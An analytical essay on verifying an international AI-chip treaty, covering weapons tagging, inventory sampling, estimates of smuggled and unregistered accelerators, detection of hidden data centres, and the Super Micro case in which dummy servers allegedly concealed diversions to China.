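Fetter and Garwin wrote in 1989 that tags turn a numerical limit into "a ban on untagged items". If inspectors find a single missile without a valid tag, the country has broken the treaty, and nobody needs to know the total. In *Tags* (1990), Fetter and Garwin applied the idea to a possible limit on more than 140,000 conventional weapons in 21 European and North American countries.

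#### Why the tag must resist forgery

An anti-counterfeiting mark protects a buyer from a fake product. In arms control, the tagged missiles are real, working weapons, and the danger is that a country will keep more of them than it is allowed. It could do this by forging tags rather than missiles, because each fake tag would let an extra real missile pass as a permitted one.

One way to prevent copying is to blow glitter into a layer of epoxy on the missile and photograph the pattern. The proposal that inspired PUFs used reflective particles in much the same way. The pattern need not be secret, since nobody can reproduce it in three dimensions. An electronic tag could instead hold a series of secret numbers, output one at each reading and then erase it. Inspectors would compare each number with a master list, and a spy who recorded a number could not reuse it.

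The tag must also stay on its missile, or the country could move it to whichever missile the inspectors were about to see. Fetter and Garwin give the example of a tag that cannot be removed from a tank's fender. A mechanic could still unbolt the fender and use it to pass one tank after another through a checkpoint. They suggest tagging the turret instead, which is a large part of the tank's value and hard to swap. A tag on the casing of an AI server would have the same weakness as one on a fender, because someone could replace the chips inside.

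Finally, a country that receives foreign electronic tags for its missiles may suspect espionage. The other side could supply twice as many tags as needed, so that the country could pick half at random and take them apart.

#### Someone still has to look

Fetter and Garwin say plainly that tags cannot find a hidden stockpile. An untagged missile proves a violation only if someone sees it. They estimate the chance for a country that has put 100 untagged missiles in an area open to inspection. Each inspection covers 1% of the area, and inspectors have a 20% chance of spotting any missile in the part they search. With four inspections a year there are eight in two years. If the missiles are scattered independently, the chance of finding at least one is:

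1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.20)^(100 × 8) = 1 − 0.998⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

This is a good result for so little searching, and it holds however many missiles the treaty allows. But it depends on where the untagged missiles are. If all 100 were together in one spot, each inspection would have at most a 1% chance of reaching them, and eight inspections would find them less than 8% of the time. If they were in a warehouse outside the inspection area, the inspections would have no chance of finding them.

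Tags still make hidden missiles less useful. The owner cannot repair them or train with them at declared bases, where inspectors might see them, so it needs a second, secret set of facilities. Those facilities are expensive and let more people in on the secret, which an accident such as a train crash could also expose.

A more awkward problem is that the inspected country controls access. If it has an untagged missile on a base, it will probably delay or refuse the inspection. Fetter and Garwin warn that once tags exist, other governments may accept only an untagged missile as evidence of a violation, even though inspectors are unlikely ever to be shown one. In practice, those governments would have to act on weaker evidence, such as repeated refusals.

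The treaty must also clearly define what requires a tag. Fetter and Garwin imagine a limit on troops, with identity cards as tags. An inspector stops a man in uniform who has a weapon but no card, and the government replies that he is a police officer. An untagged chip close to the treaty's performance threshold would raise a similar dispute.

### Buddy tags

Owners of nuclear warheads may object to having anything attached to the weapons, for safety and secrecy reasons. In the early 1990s Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, proposed keeping each tag near a warhead instead of attaching it. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, revived the idea and built a prototype of this "buddy tag".

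Suppose a country declares 100 warheads and receives 100 tags. It secretly has 104, with 54 at site A and 50 at site B, and keeps 50 tags at each. An inspection would go as follows:

1. The inspectors announce that they are coming to site A, and traffic in and out stops.
2. Staff at the site switch on the 50 tags. Each contains a motion sensor, which should raise an alarm if anyone moves the tag more than a metre.
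3. The inspectors arrive a day or two later, check that the tags are authentic and see that no alarm has gone off.
4. They count 50 tags and 54 warheads, which proves a violation.

The country cannot bring four tags over from site B, because the sensors would register the journey. It also must not be able to remove four warheads before the inspectors arrive, so someone has to watch the site's perimeter. This is harder for warheads than for missiles because warheads are smaller, and DeLand and colleagues did not cover how to do this in their project. They also want inspectors to be able to enter other rooms large enough to hold a warhead, since staff could hide the four extra ones elsewhere on the site.

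Any tag can stand for any warhead, so the inspectors learn nothing about how individual warheads move between sites. This secrecy also allows the country to replace a warhead with a mock-up. If it removes five real warheads from site B and puts five convincing models in their place, the inspectors still count 50 tags and 50 apparent warheads. Reviewers raised this objection repeatedly. A fixed tag protects better against such swaps if nobody can detach it, but a tag on a closed missile container would not show whether the missile was still inside.

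DeLand and colleagues reply that the five removed warheads no longer have tags, so finding them would prove a violation. This is true, but someone would again have to look in the right place. Their stronger suggestion is that inspectors could pick a few warheads at random and measure them to confirm that they are real. An inventory built on buddy tags therefore requires authenticating the items as well as the tags.

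### How many items to check

Testing every item in a large inventory may be impractical, so inspectors take a random sample. Suppose a registry lists 10,000 chips and their owner has secretly removed a fraction *f* of them. A randomly chosen chip is still there with probability 1 − *f*. If inspectors make *n* independent checks, the probability that they find a chip in its place every time is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability that they discover at least one missing chip is therefore:

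*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% are missing and the inspectors make 59 checks:

*P* = 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

Checking 59 chips out of 10,000 is thus very likely to reveal that some of the 500 are missing. Small losses are much harder to detect:

| Share missing | Missing from 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 500 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 |

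As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed is three divided by the share of chips missing. The size of the registry hardly matters, so 59 checks would work equally well for a million chips with 50,000 missing. However, a clean result from 59 checks is weak evidence against a smaller loss. If 100 of the 10,000 chips were missing, the sample would detect any missing chips only about 45% of the time.

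The formula allows inspectors to draw the same chip twice. The IAEA uses a version for samples without repeats:

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

*N* is the number of items, β is the accepted risk of finding nothing, and *D* is the number of missing items that would matter. For ten missing chips out of 10,000 and a risk of 5%, the formula gives 2,589 checks instead of 2,995. Nuclear inspectors derive *D* from the amount of material needed for a bomb. A chip treaty would need a comparable threshold, and setting it low would make inspections expensive.

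Both formulas assume that the owner cannot predict which chips the inspectors will choose, and that a check always recognises a missing one. If the owner has put decoys in the empty places, the second assumption may fail. Let *q* be the probability that a check exposes a decoy:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ

If *q* is 50%, the chance that 59 checks reveal a 5% loss falls from 95% to about 78%. If the decoys are perfect, *q* is zero, so *P* is also zero no matter how many chips the inspectors examine.

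Even a perfect test would not detect chips that were never registered, because inspectors draw the sample from the registry. If the owner has hidden another 5,000 chips, *f* and *n* stay the same, and so does *P*. The inspectors could check all 10,000 registered chips and find every one in place without learning anything about the hidden 5,000.

To learn about those chips, they need information from outside the registry. They can search other buildings, as in the missile example, or compare the registry with independent production and sales records. If chipmakers' records show that 15,000 chips went to this owner, the missing entries are obvious before anyone opens a server.

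## Why hidden genuine accelerators are a treaty's main worry

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows how much can depend on unregistered chips. It would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and China would lead the member states, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. These would begin with finding the chips, because large training runs need many of them.

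### What owners would have to declare

The chip rules apply to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They also apply if the chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them. The chips do not have to be in one building, since a fast enough network link also makes them a cluster. For such clusters the draft sets these duties:

1. Within 120 days, each country brings all its clusters into declared sites that inspectors can visit. A large data centre can stay where it is, and owners keep their property.
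2. By the same deadline, each country submits a register with the location, type and quantity of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
3. Anyone who wants to move chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for the technical body to approve. Inspectors may watch the move.
4. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction.
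5. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.

Groups of up to 16 H100s can stay outside the system, as long as the owner does not link them or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring.

The limit of 16 is partly a matter of arithmetic. The draft assumes 8-bit arithmetic and chips that run at half their peak speed, which gives about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100:

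16 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

A hobbyist with 16 chips could reach the level that needs approval in a week, but reaching the banned level of 10²⁴ operations would take a hundred times as long, or two years.

The two-year figure is for training a new model. For further training of a model that existed before the treaty, the draft's ban starts lower, at 10²³ operations. The same 16 chips, a group small enough to stay off the register, would reach that in 73 days.

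Larger clusters are much faster. The last column of the table gives the draft's timetable for finding every cluster above each size.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When authorities should have found them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable does not match the treaty text, which requires the whole register by day 120. Even an honest government's register would probably lack some of the smaller clusters for most of the first two years.

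### Chips that smugglers have already moved

Some chips would be unrecorded when the treaty began. The draft estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China, but it cites no source for that range.

The nearest earlier estimate is by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to CNAS's press release on the paper (2025), they estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024. Their estimate covers only that year, and its lower end is a tenth of the draft's. The draft's range could be an extrapolation from it to other years, but the draft contains no such calculation.

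Grunewald and Fist's evidence includes 132 advertisements for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock sellers claimed to have implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and two of them may advertise the same chips.

Later work supports the draft's order of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Customs records also show a gap, much as they did for cigarettes in the 1990s. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25,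 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is hard to attribute to record-keeping.

Buyers paid for these chips because they work, and a treaty would have to find them for the same reason.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for putting hidden genuine chips ahead of counterfeits can be set out as follows:

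1. A secret project to train a powerful model needs many working AI chips.
2. Counterfeits do not supply them.
3. Nobody presents a hidden chip for authentication.
4. An authentication test gives a result only for a chip that someone presents.
5. Authentication alone therefore does not find the chips of a secret project.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any objection has to be to one of the premises.

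Developers of leading models now use thousands of specialised chips, but the draft treaty cites evidence that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 37 in three years. A method other than deep learning might need even fewer. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.

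A secret project might also rent registered chips and disguise its training run as permitted work. Because every chip would be in its declared place, inspectors would have to monitor what the chips do to detect the violation.

The premise that counterfeits are useless is too broad. The Pentagon's wide definition of counterfeit includes a used H100 sold as new, which still computes. A successful clone would compute too, and because the draft defines AI chips by what they can do, not by who made them, it would count towards the limit of 16. A better premise is that a fake is useless to the project if it has no computing power, and is otherwise one more chip that the project has to hide.

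Hidden chips are not normally presented for any test. The main exception would be a chip built with a lock that stops it after a set time unless it receives a new licence. If the body that issues licences first checks the chip's identity against the register, the owner of a hidden chip has to reveal it or lose the use of it. The draft mentions a version in which several countries must approve each licence. Such a scheme needs authentication, because otherwise an owner could use the identity of one registered chip to obtain licences for many hidden ones.

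This exception does not cover the chips now in use, which have no such lock. An owner could avoid one by declining the software update that added it. According to the draft, the security of present chips also probably would not withstand a government's efforts to break it. The draft cites an estimate that locks able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Factories would then have to make the new chips, or engineers would have to refit the old ones.

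Genuine chips that a factory makes but never registers are a harder case. As when a contract factory overproduces, each surplus chip is identical to a registered one. It also leaves no gap in the register, just as Iraq's undeclared uranium left none in the nuclear accounts. A designer who controls the keys that unlock the chips could limit the surplus, but the designer might be cooperating with a government.

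The draft's remedy is to monitor the ingredients too, especially high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts and which two or three firms dominate. Suppose each accelerator takes six stacks of this memory. If memory makers have shipped 6.6 million stacks and chip factories report one million accelerators, then:

6,600,000 − 6 × 1,000,000 = 600,000 stacks left over

The surplus stacks are enough for 100,000 more accelerators. Some stacks will be in storage or will have failed, so the surplus doesn't prove that the accelerators exist, but inspectors can use it to work out how many to ask about.

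The argument therefore holds for nearly all the chips in use today, though it would weaken if chips with licence locks replaced them. Authentication is still needed, because an owner who removes registered chips may leave decoys in their place.

### Three tasks, and why detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of a chip treaty into three tasks:

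- keeping monitored chips compliant, so that nobody uses a declared site for forbidden training
- tracking new chips, so that every one goes from the factory into a monitored site
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that nobody declared.

They expect detection to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, because authorities cannot shut down a site they have not found. Authorities have a last resort in the other two tasks. They can have a declared site's power cut if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing, and they can have a factory's production stopped if inspectors cannot track its output. Both options work for small clusters as well as large ones, although enforcement costs more as the number of sites rises.

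The outward signs of a data centre also fade as it shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten trace this through three sizes:

- A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building itself may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the combination stands out.
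- A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets.
- A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. It draws about 100 kilowatts, which is unremarkable among the millions of medium-sized commercial customers in the United States.

Success in one task makes the others easier. If authorities track all new chips, the hidden stock cannot grow, so they need to search for it only once, when the treaty begins. The stock would also shrink, since AI chips generally last only several years. But if the treaty's research ban failed and methods kept improving threefold a year, each working chip could do 81 times as much after four years. Even if half the hidden chips had failed by then, the rest could do about 40 times as much as the original stock.

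Existing proposals concentrate on monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals into 15 kinds for keeping monitored chips compliant, 11 for tracking new chips and eight for detecting hidden capacity. They list no detection measures for two of the proposals, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The count is a rough guide, because it depends on how they grouped the measures, and one good satellite programme may be as useful as several kinds of paperwork. They do not conclude that researchers should switch to detection, because progress there may be harder.

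### The case that large sites cannot stay hidden

According to the draft treaty, large sites would be hard to hide. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and even commercial satellite images show the transmission lines it needs. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible. The draft suggests that inspectors visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters draw comparable power and someone could convert one into a data centre. By the draft's estimate, intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s.

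Production records help because a few firms make and own most of the chips. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An investigator with the makers' sales records would know where most of the chips first went.

A large site also needs many people to build and run it, and any of them might talk. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three informants shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch settled a case for $415 million in 2016. Wasil and colleagues also propose regular in-person interviews, because someone who exposes a secret government programme may risk prison and the government may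 cut staff off from outsiders.

The case is strongest when several methods work together. Suppose that satellites, electricity records, sales records and informants each have a 50% chance of exposing a site. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

An owner who plans carefully can make several detection methods fail together. An underground site with its own generators may defeat both satellites and electricity records, which would reduce the chance of detection to 75%. Wasil and colleagues list similar tricks, such as putting the data centre inside a power station or pumping its heat into a large body of water.

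The evidence that satellites can find sites of 10 megawatts comes mainly from one open-source project, an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. It was not tested on sites whose owners were trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they add that intelligence agencies may have methods unknown to outsiders.

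Whether finding large sites is enough depends on the treaty's limit. Under the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, it would not be enough, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the limit in 12 days. Two of the other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which even 10,000 hidden H100s would need more than three years to reach. Authorities who could reliably find any larger cluster would therefore have a good chance of stopping a violation in time. However, the higher limit would also allow much more powerful models to be trained legally.

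### Twenty million chips, and what one per cent could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips lack a known owner. They give a world total of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them:

20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

About 1.1 million of the remainder belong to Chinese customers and 3.4 million to other owners, some known and some not.

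The unit is almost certainly the H100-equivalent, not the physical chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) implies the same total, since it attributes about 5 million H100-equivalents to Google and gives that as a quarter of the world's total. The distinction matters to inspectors because serial numbers are assigned to physical chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, so seven of them would exceed the draft's limit of 16.

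The total has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped Google chips equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring the stock to about 60 million by the end of December.

Suppose a register based on the 2025 total was wrong by just 1%:

1% of 20.2 million = 202,000 H100-equivalents

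202,000 ÷ 16 = 12,625 groups of 16

Each of those groups would be small enough to stay outside the declared sites. In groups of 17, the same 202,000 chips would make 11,882 illegal clusters. With a stock of 60 million chips, the same 1% would make 37,500 groups of 16. The danger depends on whether someone can bring the chips together. A group of 16 would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but all 202,000 chips in one data centre would need about 83 minutes.

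Public estimates are far from accurate to 1%. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake that had inflated its ownership total by around 1 million H100-equivalents (5%), or 62,500 groups of 16. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from those of "Other" owners.

The makers' invoices would give governments much better information, but they do not show what happened to a chip after it was sold. If a company scrapped a server in 2024 and kept no record, the server's chips look the same in the accounts as chips hidden in a bunker. The draft treaty's destruction certificates would solve this only for chips that owners scrap after the treaty takes effect.

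#### Why an unknown owner is weak evidence

A chip can lack a publicly known owner without being hidden. Epoch AI works from company reports, analysts' estimates and news stories, so it can name the largest buyers but has to group many of the rest together. That group includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that train their own models, and scientific bodies such as the US national laboratories. Most have never published a list of their chips, but the sellers know who they are, and the tax office may too.

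Knowing who owns the chips does not show which building they are in, either. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the 20.2 million. A company could hold millions of chips, publish its total honestly and still keep 10,000 at a site unknown to outsiders. Many smuggled chips had a lawful first buyer, and a researcher who works from sales figures may still attribute them to that buyer.

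Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million chips, leaving on the order of a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if the owners of the other chips are not hiding any, which cannot be assumed in a treaty between rivals. The draft's designers expect China and the United States to suspect each other of hiding chips.

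### Medicine tracing as a model for chips

One way to reduce the number of unknown owners is to require a record each time a chip changes hands. Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to verify an AI treaty, including building automatic location tracking into every powerful chip. They cite the IAEA's tracking of nuclear material and the US Drug Supply Chain Security Act as precedents. They quote the law's aim of tracing medicines "at the package level" but do not explain how far the comparison with chips holds.

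Several parts of the law would suit chips well. It shows that a government can require a whole industry to number individual items and pass on a record with each sale, and it sets deadlines for answering an investigator's questions. This should be easier for chips, because there are far fewer of them than packs of medicine and each costs enough to justify some paperwork. If every reseller of an H100 had to keep the buyer's name for six years, an investigator who found one in the wrong country could trace it back from firm to firm, as Gilead did with its bottle of Biktarvy.

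That trace began with a bottle that someone had already bought, however. A hidden chip offers no such starting point, and the drug law has no central register in which its absence might show. The law differs from what a chip treaty needs in other ways too:

| | US medicine tracing | What a chip treaty needs |
|---|---|---|
| What creates a record | A sale between firms | Any move, including one between an owner's own buildings |
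| When tracing ends | When a pharmacy dispenses the medicine | When officials certify the chip's destruction |
| Who can see the records | Each firm keeps its own and answers requests | Inspectors, without having to ask the suspect |
| Who might cheat | Dishonest traders, whom the state can prosecute | Possibly the state itself |

The most important difference is where tracing ends. A patient uses up a bottle of tablets within weeks, so lawmakers had little reason to trace it beyond the pharmacy. A chip becomes relevant to a treaty only once it reaches its user, and it can then run for years. Under a law copied from the medicine rules, tracing would stop just as the risk began. The law would also miss rentals, because a cloud company can rent 10,000 chips to a new customer without selling any.

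Wasil and colleagues want chips to report their own position, which medicine bottles do not do. The drug law is therefore a precedent for sales records, but not evidence that location tracking inside a device would work against an owner who tampers with it. The EU's tobacco register, which officials can search, is a closer model for the records. The draft treaty goes further by requiring approval before each move and a new register every 90 days, but both duties fall on governments and owners who have admitted to having the chips.

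## Diverted AI servers and the dummies shown to inspectors

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The servers came from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that the group hid the loss by showing inspectors non-working replicas. The case suggests that finding fakes and finding diverted goods are not always separate tasks, since the fakes allegedly concealed the diversion.

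The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court. The account below is the prosecutors' version.

### The route to China

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the route the servers took. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company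 then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China without the required export licence.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that news reports often incorrectly give as the amount diverted. The Department of Justice specifies a diverted amount only for the few weeks from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, attributes the rush to new export restrictions that the US government had announced in January and that were due to start on 13 May. Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

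### Two audits and a government inspection

Company-1 had become Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, and its growth worried the manufacturer's compliance staff. They put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had the holds removed, and that Chang also helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

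For an audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own staff. A more rigorous audit followed in August 2025. By then the servers were in China, so Sun and Chang filled Company-1's warehouses with replicas in Super Micro boxes. Sun estimated that the job would need about 100 people, forklift operators and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. Gerut adds that Company-1 paid for Super Micro's compliance worker to be entertained elsewhere during the audit.

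Sun told Liaw afterwards that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the compliance team recorded the same number. The number of replicas among them is less clear. The Department of Justice refers to thousands of dummies, whereas Gerut, citing the indictment, writes of hundreds staged for that audit.

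In December 2025 the US Department of Commerce sent an officer to check that the servers were where they were listed in the paperwork. The day before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, attached them to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions while posing as "Michael", an employee of Company-1's law firm. Prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection and do not say in their announcement whether it succeeded.

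### What Sun admitted and what remains alleged

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The four counts included conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, and the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. EconoTimes dates the written agreement to 12 November and reports that it requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask him to. The October date for the plea is secure because a court filing had made the plea public by 9 October.

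The guilty plea establishes Sun's part in a conspiracy to smuggle servers, but not every detail in the indictment. The text messages, the 100 helpers and the count of 2,107 remain prosecutors' allegations. The plea does not prove that Liaw or Chang took part. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports, and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors believe that Chang is living in Taiwan.

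Super Micro is not a defendant. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's statement that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the compliance department had apparently failed to detect it. But the department had been suspicious enough to hold shipments and order audits, so the failure was in checking what was inside the boxes.

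### When a fake hides the loss of a real item

The dummies are the strongest objection to separating counterfeiting sharply from diversion. Counterfeiters usually want to sell their fakes, but nobody tried to sell these replicas. Their only purpose was to hide the missing genuine servers from a count, just as the ten fake boxes of medicine hid a shortage of ten in the stocktaking example. An auditor who checked only for diversion and left fakes to somebody else would have reported that all 2,107 servers were present.

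A clerk who scans a replica labelled with a genuine server's serial number will find a valid entry, because the scan checks only the sticker. An inventory's reliability therefore depends on checking that each number belongs to the machine that carries it.

For these replicas a crude check would have been enough. They did not work, so an auditor could have exposed one by plugging it in. The auditor would not have needed to try many. Suppose that only half of the 2,107 units were dummies and that the auditor chose five at random to switch on. The chance of finding at least one dummy would be:

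1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Such a test could have been very useful in August 2025, because Liaw allegedly placed new orders within days of the audit. If the auditor had reported dummies, Super Micro would have had strong reason to stop supplying Company-1.

A perfect test would have shown that the machines in the boxes were not the ones Super Micro had sold, but it would have come too late to stop the servers that left in April and May, and it could not have located them. According to the Department of Justice, the defendants' encrypted messages with brokers and Company-1 contained the delivery addresses in China. An investigator needed those messages, an informant, or a shipping record to learn where the real servers had gone.

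A test is useful only if someone carries it out. According to prosecutors, one auditor was chosen for being friendly and another was away from the warehouse. The conspirators seem to have doubted that entertainment alone would be enough, since they also paid to stage replicas. Even so, independent auditors who insisted on choosing which boxes to open might have achieved more than the auditors who were sent would have with a sophisticated identity check.

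Auditors could have spotted another warning sign without examining the servers. Company-1 was supposedly buying them for its own use, but it showed them to auditors in boxes in a warehouse. AI servers lose value quickly, so a real user would want to run them. An auditor could have asked for the electricity bills of the data centres named in the leases.

The objection therefore holds for counting the servers, but not for the search that has to follow when some are missing.

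Smugglers sometimes disguise the genuine item instead. In a Houston case described by EconoTimes, prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and put on labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist. Authentication could expose this kind of diversion, because a customs officer who tested a SANDKYAN unit would find an Nvidia chip inside and have good reason to stop the shipment. Diverted chips normally pass every test, but here the label would not match the chip.

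### Decoys in a treaty's stores and shredders

The draft treaty described earlier would gather AI chips into declared sites and count a broken chip as working until officials certified its destruction. An owner who wanted to secretly keep some chips could store decoys in their place or have decoys destroyed instead.

Decoys are harder to detect in storage than in a running data centre. An inspector can check that a chip in use draws power, gives off heat and returns results. A chip in a sealed box does none of these things, whether it is genuine or a replica. If an owner removes 500 chips from a store of 10,000 and leaves replicas carrying the original stickers, inspectors who count boxes will still find 10,000. They can correct the mistake on a later visit, though, because the replicas will still be there to examine.

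Destruction removes that second chance. Suppose an owner is required to destroy 1,000 registered chips and slips in 100 decoys:

1,000 registered − 1,000 destroyed = 0 remaining

The account balances, but the register lists 100 working chips as scrap. No later inspection of the site can reveal the substitution, because the shredder has destroyed the evidence. The certificates would incriminate the owner only if someone found one of the 100 chips.

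An inspector must therefore confirm that an item works, that it is the registered one, and that nobody has already counted it at another site. The table shows why two of these checks are not enough.

| What the owner presents | Does it work? | Is it the registered item? | Is it counted only once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registered server casing, with the chips taken out | No | Yes, by its number | Yes |
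| A cheaper working chip with a copied number | Yes | No | Yes |
| A registered chip that inspectors counted yesterday at another site | Yes | Yes | No |

Inspectors can check that a chip works by starting it and seeing whether it completes a known calculation at the speed expected of that model. A challenge-and-response test can show which chip it is, if someone recorded its responses or its key beforehand. Neither test can reveal that a chip has been counted twice, because a chip moved overnight from one site to another is still genuine, working and registered. To find double counts, inspectors have to check the identities recorded at every site for repeats.

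This comparison needs a register that lists a serial number for each chip, but the draft treaty calls for serial numbers only where they are available. If the register lists just 5,000 chips of one type at each of two sites, inspectors have no serial numbers to compare. They would have to visit both sites at once or stop traffic between them during the count, much as the buddy tag plan stops traffic around a warhead store.

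Broken chips are the hardest to check. A dead chip cannot run a calculation or answer a challenge, so an inspector cannot use those tests to tell it from a decoy. The decoy could also be a genuine chip. An owner could buy dead chips of the right model as scrap, give them the serial numbers of working ones and send them to the shredder instead. An X-ray would show a real Nvidia processor of the expected type. To catch the swap, inspectors would need a physical record of each chip from when it still worked, such as a photograph of a surface pattern that nobody can reproduce.

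Inspectors could also compare failure rates. If similar data centres lose 5% of their chips a year and one reports 12%, the excess could be due to poor cooling or to an owner declaring good chips broken, as a dishonest contract factory might.

Whatever test they use, inspectors would have to keep the chip in sight until it is destroyed. If a chip passes in the morning and is shredded in the afternoon, the owner has several hours to swap it.

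Company-1's dummies are probably a poor guide to what a government could do. They did not run, and cameras at the warehouse recorded two people preparing them. A state that hosts a treaty site could build decoys that run, if only slowly, and it would control the cameras, the guards and the roads. But treaty inspectors could expect deception and bring their own equipment, while Super Micro's auditors were checking on a valued customer.

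### What brought other diversions to light

EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five US smuggling prosecutions, including the Super Micro case, and Constantin mentions a Californian man charged in autumn 2026 with sending $300 million worth of servers to China. For a treaty, it is more useful to compare how investigators discovered the smuggling.

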